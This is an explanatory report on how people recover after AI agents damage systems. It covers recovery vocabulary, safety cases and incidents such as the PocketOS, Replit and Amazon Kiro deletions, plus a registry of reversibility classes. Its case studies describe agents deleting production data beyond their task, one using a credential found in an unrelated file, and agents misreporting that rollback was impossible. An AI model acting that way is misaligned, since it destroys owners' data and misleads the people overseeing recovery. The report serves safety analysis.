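# Recovery after damage by AI agents: recoverability as part of deployment safety

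## What is recoverability, and what does it have to do with a safety case?

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to run commands or change data, often without a person approving each step. Recoverability is the degree to which identified people can restore an acceptable state after damage, in a known time and at a known cost. It matters once an agent holds working credentials for systems that other people depend on.

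Suppose an online shop has given an AI agent the job of tidying its database. The agent deletes the customer table, which it has mistaken for old test data. Its credentials are valid, so the database carries out the command as it would for any administrator. Within minutes customers can no longer log in, and the staff want to know whether anyone can restore the table.

### Who is involved, and at what stage

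Recovery can involve up to four companies. The developer trained the AI model. The vendor sells the agent product that runs on it. The deployer, here the shop, put the agent to use. The platform, here a cloud company, hosts the systems the agent acts on. One company can fill several of these roles, for instance by selling a coding agent and hosting the databases that the agent manages. The split matters after a deletion because the shop has to deal with angry customers, while the platform may hold the only backups and the vendor may hold the only full log of the agent's commands.

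Prevention comes before the damage. The shop could have withheld the permission to delete tables, or required a person to approve each deletion. Detection is finding out about the damage, ideally from an alert when the number of customer records drops to zero rather than from a complaint. Containment keeps the damage from spreading, as when an engineer revokes the agent's credentials before it gets to the table of orders. Recovery restores the customer records. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), make much the same distinctions, calling the stages Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover and treating containment as part of the response. They also note that recovery has become much harder. When the guide's previous version came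 out in 2012, organisations usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

The NIST guide focuses on attacks, and all its examples of incidents involve an attacker, so the shop's case fits it awkwardly. Its definition of an incident covers harm to data "without lawful authority", but the agent had that authority. The definition also includes violations of security or acceptable-use policies, so the deletion would count if the shop had a rule against it.

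### The vocabulary of recovery

A recovery path is everything needed for restoration: saved state, authority to restore it, a working procedure and someone able to carry it out. If one of these is missing, the rest may be worthless. For example, a perfect backup is of little use to a company whose only database engineer has left. Remediation capacity is the staff, tools, access and money for repair that an organisation has ready before anything goes wrong.

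Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded state, such as last night's copy of the database. Compensation is an action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse exactly, such as a refund for a wrong charge or an apology and a voucher for a lost order. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of which agent actions people can reverse, points out that an action can do serious harm before any compensation arrives. Irreversible harm is harm that neither rollback nor compensation can remedy, such as a death or the disclosure of a secret. If the agent had published the customer table instead of deleting it, the shop would still have every record, but restoring a backup would not make the data private again.

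Two numbers describe how good a recovery has to be. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable time between a disruption and the return of service. NIST's *RTO* glossary entry defines it as how long a system's components can be in recovery before the organisation's mission suffers. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, measured as time back to the last usable copy. NIST's *RPO* entry defines it as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data. Suppose the shop makes its only backup at 2:00 each night. After a deletion at 11:40, even a flawless restoration loses nine hours and forty minutes of new registrations and changed addresses. That backup schedule could not meet an RPO of one hour, whatever the agent did.

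Soft delete hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period, during which someone can undo the deletion. With soft delete switched on, the shop might be able to restore its table in minutes. The blast radius is everything that a single mistake or credential can reach. If the agent's credentials also covered the backups, the backups were inside the blast radius, and the same run of commands could have destroyed them along with the table. If the credentials covered administration of the cloud account itself, the shop might need account recovery, in which a provider returns control of an account to an owner who has lost access.

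Whether the agent had permission to delete the table is a separate question from whether anyone can undo the deletion. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log that lists every deleted record may meet only the first condition. A shop that has to phone the platform's support desk fails the second, though it may still get its table back after waiting for support.

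*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses "recoverability" in a narrower sense, to mean a system's ability to choose where an interrupted agent may safely resume its work, or to hold it back. In the paper's example, a document has two saved versions. The older one passed a required check, the newer one failed it, and then one of the agent's tool calls failed. Restarting from the newest version would be easy, but it would be wrong because that version failed the check. This sense of the word concerns the agent's own unfinished task more than the repair of someone else's property, but in both cases a saved state is not always a fit place to restart. For example, the backup that the shop makes at noon on the Tuesday accurately copies a database with no customers in it, so restoring that backup would not bring the customer records back.

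### Reliability, shutdown and reporting

Reliability is how dependably a system does its job. An agent that deletes the wrong table once in a hundred thousand tasks is very reliable, but that one deletion may be permanent. An unreliable agent that blunders every week may do little lasting harm if an engineer can restore the database to an earlier state in a minute.

Sources disagree on whether recoverability is part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide agent reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and define safety as a limit on how severe failures get. Recoverability is not one of the four. Their example of a serious violation is an unintended DELETE statement, the database command for removing records, but their formula for severity doesn't measure whether the records can be restored.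 Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include recoverability among the things to measure. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, lists it under reliability. According to the reference page *Reliability*, the standard defines a recoverable product as one that can recover the affected data and re-establish the desired state after a failure. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) added safety as a separate quality with five parts, none of which is recoverability: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration.

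Shutting an agent down is a form of containment, which stops further damage but does not repair damage already done. Pan and colleagues list kill switches, which halt an agent immediately, and rollback as controls for different kinds of failure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with little supervision, notes that cancelling a tool call does not remove data the agent has already copied, and that reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a public release. The paper recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by whether the command ran.

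Incident reporting can help other people avoid the same accident, and it may bring in someone who knows how to fix the damage, but a shop that promptly reports losing its customer records could still be unable to restore them. Nelson and colleagues list reporting and notification separately from recovery in their account of what organisations do after an incident.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Whoever wants to run the system bears the burden of proof. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that the system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, and that the argument has to be about outcomes, so showing that a checklist was followed is not enough.

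*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent can tidy the shop's database without an unacceptable risk of lasting loss of customer records". The argument is the reasoning that links the claim to the facts. Here, it might be that the agent's credentials do not permit it to delete tables, so a planning error cannot remove one. The evidence establishes those facts, perhaps through a test log showing that the database refused fifty attempted deletions. A safety case also has assumptions, such as that nobody widens the agent's permissions and that the model behind it stays the same. Buhl and colleagues count assumptions as part of the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. Aircraft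 software stays frozen after certification, but Lee and colleagues doubt that it is safe to assume the same of the models in AI systems generally, because developers outside the system owner's control can update a model without notice.

Safety cases were first formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still licenses sites under that year's Nuclear Installations Act, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. Other industries, including petrochemicals and transport, had traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach because it gave companies little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. Safety cases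 later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. In nuclear power, they cover more than accident prevention. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, a safety case should justify the controls for fault and accident conditions as well as for normal operation, and its coverage should include emergency planning.

The best-known failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the aircraft had a recent safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced to the original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's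 base had no part in writing it. The safety case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation and did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire began. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He still thought safety cases invaluable when used properly, but wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

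AI companies took up safety cases in about 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their policies for managing severe risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme. Buhl and colleagues sketch the simplest kind, an inability argument that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at release. In their field, a safety case covers a system from first design to decommissioning. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded.

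This report examines the thesis that a deployment's safety argument is incomplete without evidence that recovery works, along with the factual claim that this evidence is usually missing.

### An early statement of the concern

The software engineer Jack Vanlightly made a related point, without using safety cases, in his July 2025 essay *Remediation*. Two accidents that month prompted the essay. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, and Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, lost a user's files. Most discussion of such accidents was about preventing the next one. Vanlightly wanted people to think as much about repair, and wrote that "a defining characteristic of a safe AI agent is remediation".

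Much of the essay consists of questions for anyone about to deploy an agent. What damage could it do with the tools and permissions it has? Can someone undo each potentially damaging action, or at least limit its scope? How would anyone notice the damage in a process that runs without people? Who should repair the damage? Vanlightly applies some of this to agents that only gather information, since a wrong finding can lead people or other software to make bad decisions, and someone then has to retract the finding.

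Vanlightly acknowledges that undo has limits, since nobody can unread an email. Other losses can be avoided, but only with measures taken beforehand. Without them, he warns, there may be nothing left to reverse. He borrows these measures from the design of databases and file systems: journals that record each operation before it happens, versioned data that can't be overwritten, append-only logs, and read-only backups.

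Vanlightly's most distinctive argument is that an agent with a false record of what it has done probably should not attempt to repair the damage. In the Gemini accident, a command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked and moved files one after another to a place that did not exist. By the end, its record bore no relation to what was on the disk. Because the fault that caused the damage would also spoil the repair, Vanlightly preferred to rely on people and separate systems that do not depend on the agent's account of events.

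A month earlier, *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) had noted a similar gap in academic work on AI harms of every kind. Much research identified and audited harms, but far less was known about what counts as reparation, who starts it and how well it works. Vanlightly's essay does not fill that gap. It does not explain how a deployer could show that a repair plan works, and its evidence is two accidents that users had described online. In the Replit case, the agent told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but the owner tried one anyway and recovered the data.

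## After AI agents caused damage, what was recovered and how?

More accidents have followed the two that prompted Vanlightly's essay. Five facts help in comparing such accidents: what was lost at first, which recovery path existed, who could use it, how long recovery took, and what stayed lost. News reports tend to describe the destruction in detail but the recovery poorly, partly because reporters write while the owner is still finding out what can be saved.

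### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, including their reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. PocketOS had deployed the agent, which Cursor sold and which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A cloud company called Railway hosted the data.

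Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion on X a little over 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. It encountered a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. It needed a token to do this, a string of characters that authorizes a program to act for a Railway customer, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use in place of the website. The volume turned out to hold the production database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

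Deleting the volume also deleted its ordinary backups. Railway let customers schedule backups of a volume and, according to its *Backups* page, kept daily copies for six days and monthly copies for 89. But it stored those copies in the volume itself, and Crane found a warning in the documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup that Crane believed was usable was three months old.

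Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and got a reply that such a deletion should not have been possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover anything, so PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy and kept operating. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. PocketOS's own newest customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to fix this.

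Crane's figure of 30 hours is the time PocketOS had waited for an answer, though some later accounts reported it as the length of an outage. At that point in the wait, PocketOS's customers were operating again, with large gaps in their data.

By Monday 27 April, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the message and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway also confirmed the recovery in an email to a science magazine. Recovery therefore took more than 30 hours and at most about three days.

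### Why the data had looked lost

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Railway keeps "disaster backups" of everyone's data at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, in addition to the backups that customers schedule. PocketOS could not see that anything had survived, because the API command set off a cascading delete, which spreads to every record attached to the deleted item, and the backups then looked unavailable in Railway's interface. Abdelwahab doesn't say exactly which copy the engineers restored, only that the customer was running again with all its data.

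Abdelwahab also admits that Railway handled deletions inconsistently. Users who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately with no undo.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they could not, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious and the easiest route gave the widest access. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens that confine a program to one workspace, project or environment, but describes none that confine it to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. So even a narrower token for managing the production system's domains might have been able to delete that system's data.

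The recovery was excellent in the amount of data restored but poor in speed. PocketOS got back three months of bookings that it had given up for lost. The saved state existed throughout, but only Railway's staff had the authority and the means to restore it, and for more than a day they could not say whether they would succeed. Crane suspected that either the data could not be restored or Railway was improvising a procedure. Abdelwahab does not explain the delay.

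During those hours PocketOS had to act as though the data was gone for good. It restored an old copy and rebuilt bookings by hand, work that the full recovery later made largely unnecessary. Somebody presumably also had to merge the weekend's new entries into the recovered database. Even a good recovery path is of little use in an emergency if the customer can neither see nor start it, because the customer can't plan around it. Crane's demands to the industry included published recovery commitments and backups stored apart from the data they protect. Backup standards have long required this separation. PocketOS could still log in to Railway, unlike owners who lose the cloud account itself.

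### What Railway changed, and what the change does not cover

Within days, Railway extended soft delete to the API, where every deletion now waits 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups. If this had been in place in April, Crane could probably have undone the deletion in minutes without asking anyone. The waiting period only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. A company quickly notices the loss of its whole production database, but it might not notice within 48 hours that it had lost an archive that staff open once a month.

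Abdelwahab writes that the same accident cannot happen again. This is plausible for that particular command, but a later customer took the promise to cover more than it did. The customer, docrocket-mad, runs the database of a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada and posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on Railway's forum. About 20 minutes earlier, a command inside the database had wiped out the business's booking, customer and financial records, and the dashboard showed no backups. The customer cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received.

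The answer was that the two cases differed. In April the agent had deleted a volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot in case that happens. Here the volume was intact, and the database on it had carried out a valid command. Railway could not reverse a single database command, so it could do nothing without the customer's own backups. docrocket-mad accepted this and began reconstructing the data from the database's log of changes, but added that the PocketOS post had arguably given the impression that Railway offers more protection than it does. No one in the thread blames an AI agent, but an agent with database access could issue the same command, and soft delete for volumes would not undo it.

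Restoring from an existing backup can also fail. In another thread on the forum, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer had intact backups of about 1.1 gigabytes of production data. Each restore attempt created a new volume that never attached to the service, and Railway's system then deleted it. Railway's support apologised for a long silence and passed the case back to its engineers. No AI agent was involved here either, but the customer had the saved state and permission to restore it, and lacked only a working restore procedure.

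### Data that the owner wrongly thought was gone

In the Replit accident of July 2025, the owner, Jason Lemkin, could have started the recovery at once. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for entrepreneurs. The agent had called a rollback impossible, but Replit keeps checkpoints, saved states to which a user can return, and the rollback relied on these. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) quotes Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis as saying that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer. The article gives no recovery time and mentions no data that stayed lost.

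Replit's remedy was to make the agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about recovery. That should improve the answers, but the owner still has to ask the agent that caused the damage. A restore button next to the database would not depend on the agent's answer. Vanlightly's reason for keeping a confused agent away from repairs is also a reason not to rely on its advice about them. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake in the "confession" that Crane published. It called deleting a volume the most irreversible action possible, but Railway reversed the deletion within days.

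Human owners also misjudge this. In February 2026 a venture capitalist named Davidov let Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, tidy up temporary files. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs covering 15 years. The agent used the command line, so the files bypassed the Trash, and the usual recovery tools found nothing. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to a restore feature in iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, which recovered the photographs. Davidov could have used that feature from the start but did not know about it.

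Other owners have recovered files from copies that nobody had intended as backups. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, logs each session on the user's computer, including the text of files it has read or written. In *Show HN*, the user rikk3rt describes losing research notes when the agent deleted real folders through a link it had not recognised as a link. The backup had not run for a month, so rikk3rt wrote a program that extracts files from the session logs and used it to recover the notes.

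*How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a similar recovery after a command that rewrites a project's history had also purged the old versions. The recovery took a few hours of guiding the agent through the logs. Most files came back in full, but the project's history did not.

These logs are more trustworthy than the agent's own account because they contain the file contents themselves. However, if the agent deleted a file without opening it, the log contains no text from that file to recover.

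### Thirteen hours at Amazon

In Amazon's accident, unlike the others, the same company sold the agent, deployed it and hosted the systems it damaged, so nobody had to wait for an outside support desk.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let its coding agent Kiro deal with a problem by itself. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to a Financial Times report that cited unnamed people inside Amazon and is summarised in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. A 13-hour interruption followed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026) adds that, according to the same people, the agent had the same permissions as human staff but did not need the second approval that their work normally requires.

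Amazon objected in public, which GeekWire found unusual. Amazon said the interruption was brief and came from a misconfigured role whose permissions were too broad. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. According to Amazon, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Storage and databases were unaffected, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

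Amazon's explanation is compatible with most of what the newspaper's sources described, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out. The dispute matters little for recovery, because someone had to restore the service whoever was at fault. If the sources are right about the duration, recovery took 13 hours at a company with about as much remediation capacity as any. Neither side has publicly described how the repair was done.

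Amazon responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to production systems. This makes a repeat less likely, but it would not shorten the next outage the way Railway's soft delete would.

### Losses that were partial or hard to check

In July 2026, a website lost its live database after a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to it, with permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. The developer described the loss on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) retold it for a Russian security site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), a title taken from the agent's admission.

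The cause was a seemingly harmless command in Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases. The command compares two versions of a structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a folder of saved instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from outdated instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because the old instructions did not include them.

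The agent noticed within minutes, stopped, and told the developer plainly what it had done. Lemkin had received worse information after a loss that was easier to repair. The developer restored most of the data from backups and other places where parts of it survived, but had to rebuild and refill the site. Antipov does not list what remained missing or how long the work took. The damage mainly affected the developer because it was a personal project, and it would have been much worse for a company with paying customers and the same backups.

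TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a project a developer was working on. The claim comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weak evidence that the deletion happened and cannot support a conclusion about recovery.

### The television series that an AI agent probably did not delete

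The most widely shared story of this kind in October 2026 concerned the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit. The agent had supposedly deleted everything beyond recovery, destroying hundreds of days of work. Tom's Hardware brought the story to English-speaking readers in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

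The evidence for the agent's role was thin from the start. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that on the first day the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of any AI involvement. That afternoon, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the claim as disputed. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed, and TV4's investigation attributed the deletion to human error with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named executive and an investigation outweigh anonymous sources, so the case should not count as damage by an AI agent unless better evidence turns up.

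The raw footage of TV4's reality show survived the deletion, so the show could be recovered, but editors had to cut every episode again. Prada (2026) reports in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The failed backup turned a brief disruption into a delay of at least several weeks, and would have done so whoever had deleted the files.

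### A larger collection, and its problems

A few well-known accidents are weak evidence of how common such damage is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) appears to be the largest collection of incidents so far. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data and AI security products, including Agent Guardian, so the company stands to gain if readers find the results alarming.

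Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press, research and online forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, filter and categorize the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. The cases include 65 incidents of deletion or destroyed code, mostly caused by coding agents.

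The figures need some caution because the three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may fit two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. They also do not report how often the manual review overturned the model's sorting. One of their examples of harm to organisations is an individual whose Windows drive Claude Code had largely erased, and the service disruption category includes stalled robotaxis, which have little in common with a coding agent at a command line. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is likely to be part of the explanation, but people may also have become quicker to report such accidents.

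The collection is good enough to show that there are at least dozens of public reports of destructive agents. It does not help establish what was recovered, because Halamish and Tokarev did not systematically record whether the data came back. They still describe some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost in an entry published a month after Railway announced a full restoration.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in that monitor, reports a "30-hour outage" and "significant data loss" but also leaves out the recovery. The deletion made news around the world, while the restoration three days later received less coverage. Counts of permanent losses based on such records will probably be too high.

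### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Initial loss | Recovery path | Who could use it | Time taken | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Database | Checkpoints | The owner, though the agent denied it | Not reported | Nothing reported |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Environment for one AWS service | Not made public | Amazon | 13 hours, according to unnamed staff | No data, as far as Amazon has said |
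| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database and its ordinary backups | Railway's hidden copy; a three-month-old backup | Railway for the hidden copy, PocketOS for the old one | Between 30 hours and about three days | No data, according to Railway |
| Website using Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Contents of 22 tables | Backups and scattered copies | The developer | Not reported | Some data |
| Claude Code project, September 2026 (unconfirmed) | 48,218 files | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
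| Swedish television series, October 2026 (human error, according to TV4) | Finished edit | Raw footage | The production team | Premiere moved to 2027 | The original edit |

A recovery rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because accidents that someone repairs in ten minutes rarely become news and are almost certainly missing. rikk3rt's notes came to public attention because the rescue produced a program others could use. Amazon's report on Kiro was internal, and the outage became known only because four people talked to a newspaper.

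Permanent losses go unreported too. Halamish and Tokarev write that many organisations are reluctant to disclose such incidents. A small firm that has lost its records for good may see no point in making the loss public. Without knowing how many repaired and permanent losses go unreported, nobody can say whether most damage by AI agents gets repaired.

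## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

Even without a reliable count of past repairs, researchers can work out before any accident what undoing an action would require. Waghmare and Sufi have done this for several hundred tools that agents use. In November 2026 they published five Reversibility Classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for actions that nobody can undo.

### The five classes

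| Class | Meaning | Everyday example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up a customer's address | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Whoever acted can put the earlier state back exactly | Rewording a private document that has a version history | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
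| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a shared system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing the customer list to a stranger | Never act without a person's explicit approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, authority to restore the earlier state without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Editing a private document usually meets these conditions, but editing an online shop's price list may not, because a customer could order at the wrong price before anyone notices, and restoring the old list would not undo that order.

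The class also depends on who is trying to undo the action. The deletion of PocketOS's database was at best R3 for the company, which needed Railway's staff to get it back. For a Railway engineer with access to the hidden copy, restoring the data alone might have counted as R1.

If an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines its class, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes measure how well an action can be undone, not how severe its effects are. A birthday greeting to a customer is R4 because nobody can unsend it, while a wrong charge that leaves someone unable to pay the rent may be only R2 if the shop can refund it.

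### How many tools make irreversible changes?

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The 333 tools labeled R0 change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, 31 are labeled R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3, and 115, more than half, are R4.

These labels are draft judgments that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the other 148 ratings matched the registry. Sufi's rating was higher than the registry's for 67 tools and lower for six.

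Sufi reviewed all 31 tools labelled R1 and kept only one in that class, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4, but left 30 of 34 R4 labels unchanged. The registry may therefore overstate what people can undo. However, Sufi is a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions first, so the review was not independent, and Waghmare and Sufi do not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy. Many of the differences came from unstated assumptions about things a tool's name doesn't show, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change or who would carry out the recovery.

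A count of tools also gives little idea of how often agents take irreversible actions, since an agent may read files hundreds of times for each email it sends. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most of the work is reading and editing files.

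Anthropic's figure is rough because its model Claude classified each call in isolation and presumably often could not tell whether a backup existed. And 0.8% is still one call in 125, and a busy agent may make 125 calls many times a day.

### Returning to the start is not the same as repair

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo procedures work. In the simplest test, an agent edited a text file after the researchers had saved a copy. If nobody else touched the file, putting the copy back restored it exactly. When a colleague edited the file after the agent did, putting the copy back erased the colleague's work in all eight trials, whether the colleague had changed the same line as the agent or a different paragraph.

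A three-way merge did better. It compares three versions of the file (before the agent's edit, just after it and now), so the software can distinguish the agent's changes from later ones. When the colleague had changed a separate paragraph, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four trials. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

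In one test, an agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that compared it with its starting state would have wrongly reported a perfect recovery.

Restoring a system to its state before the agent acted also erases everything other people have done since, whereas repair removes the agent's mistake and keeps the later work. The two have the same result only if nobody else has changed anything in the meantime, which is likely for a private draft and unlikely for a busy shop's order database. PocketOS had this problem when its lost database was restored after a weekend of new bookings. A recovery test on an idle system will miss the problem because there is no later work to lose.

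Other undo commands failed in less obvious ways. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, can undo a commit (a recorded version), so Waghmare and Sufi's registry had labelled committing R1. The undo worked for ordinary commits. But if the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files without the markers Git uses to recognise a merge in progress. A developer who then committed again would record an ordinary version with no link to the second line of work.

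The same kind of undo undid the wrong commit when a colleague had committed after the agent. The command steps back by one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk.

Preparation can also make an action easier to undo than its label suggests. The registry labels the SQLite tool that changes existing rows R4 because the change is final by the time the tool returns, so the database's rollback command can't reverse it. But when the researchers had saved the old values, they could restore them, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, their procedure kept the newer value.

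Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three.

All these tests are small. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to probe particular claims and ran each with two or four sample texts, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how common they are. In the tests with a colleague, the colleague always finished before the undo began. Live systems are harder because people keep working during the repair.

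### Relative reachability and reset policies

AI researchers encountered the problem with starting states years before agents held database credentials. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to keep agents that learn by trial and error from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. A ban on all irreversible actions would be too strict because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. The paper instead subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, so that the agent would break something only when the task was worth it.

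The obvious penalty is for making the starting state unreachable, but it has a flaw. Breaking one vase already makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent pays the full penalty and can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability fixes this by counting how many possible states the agent has put out of reach, compared with a baseline:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

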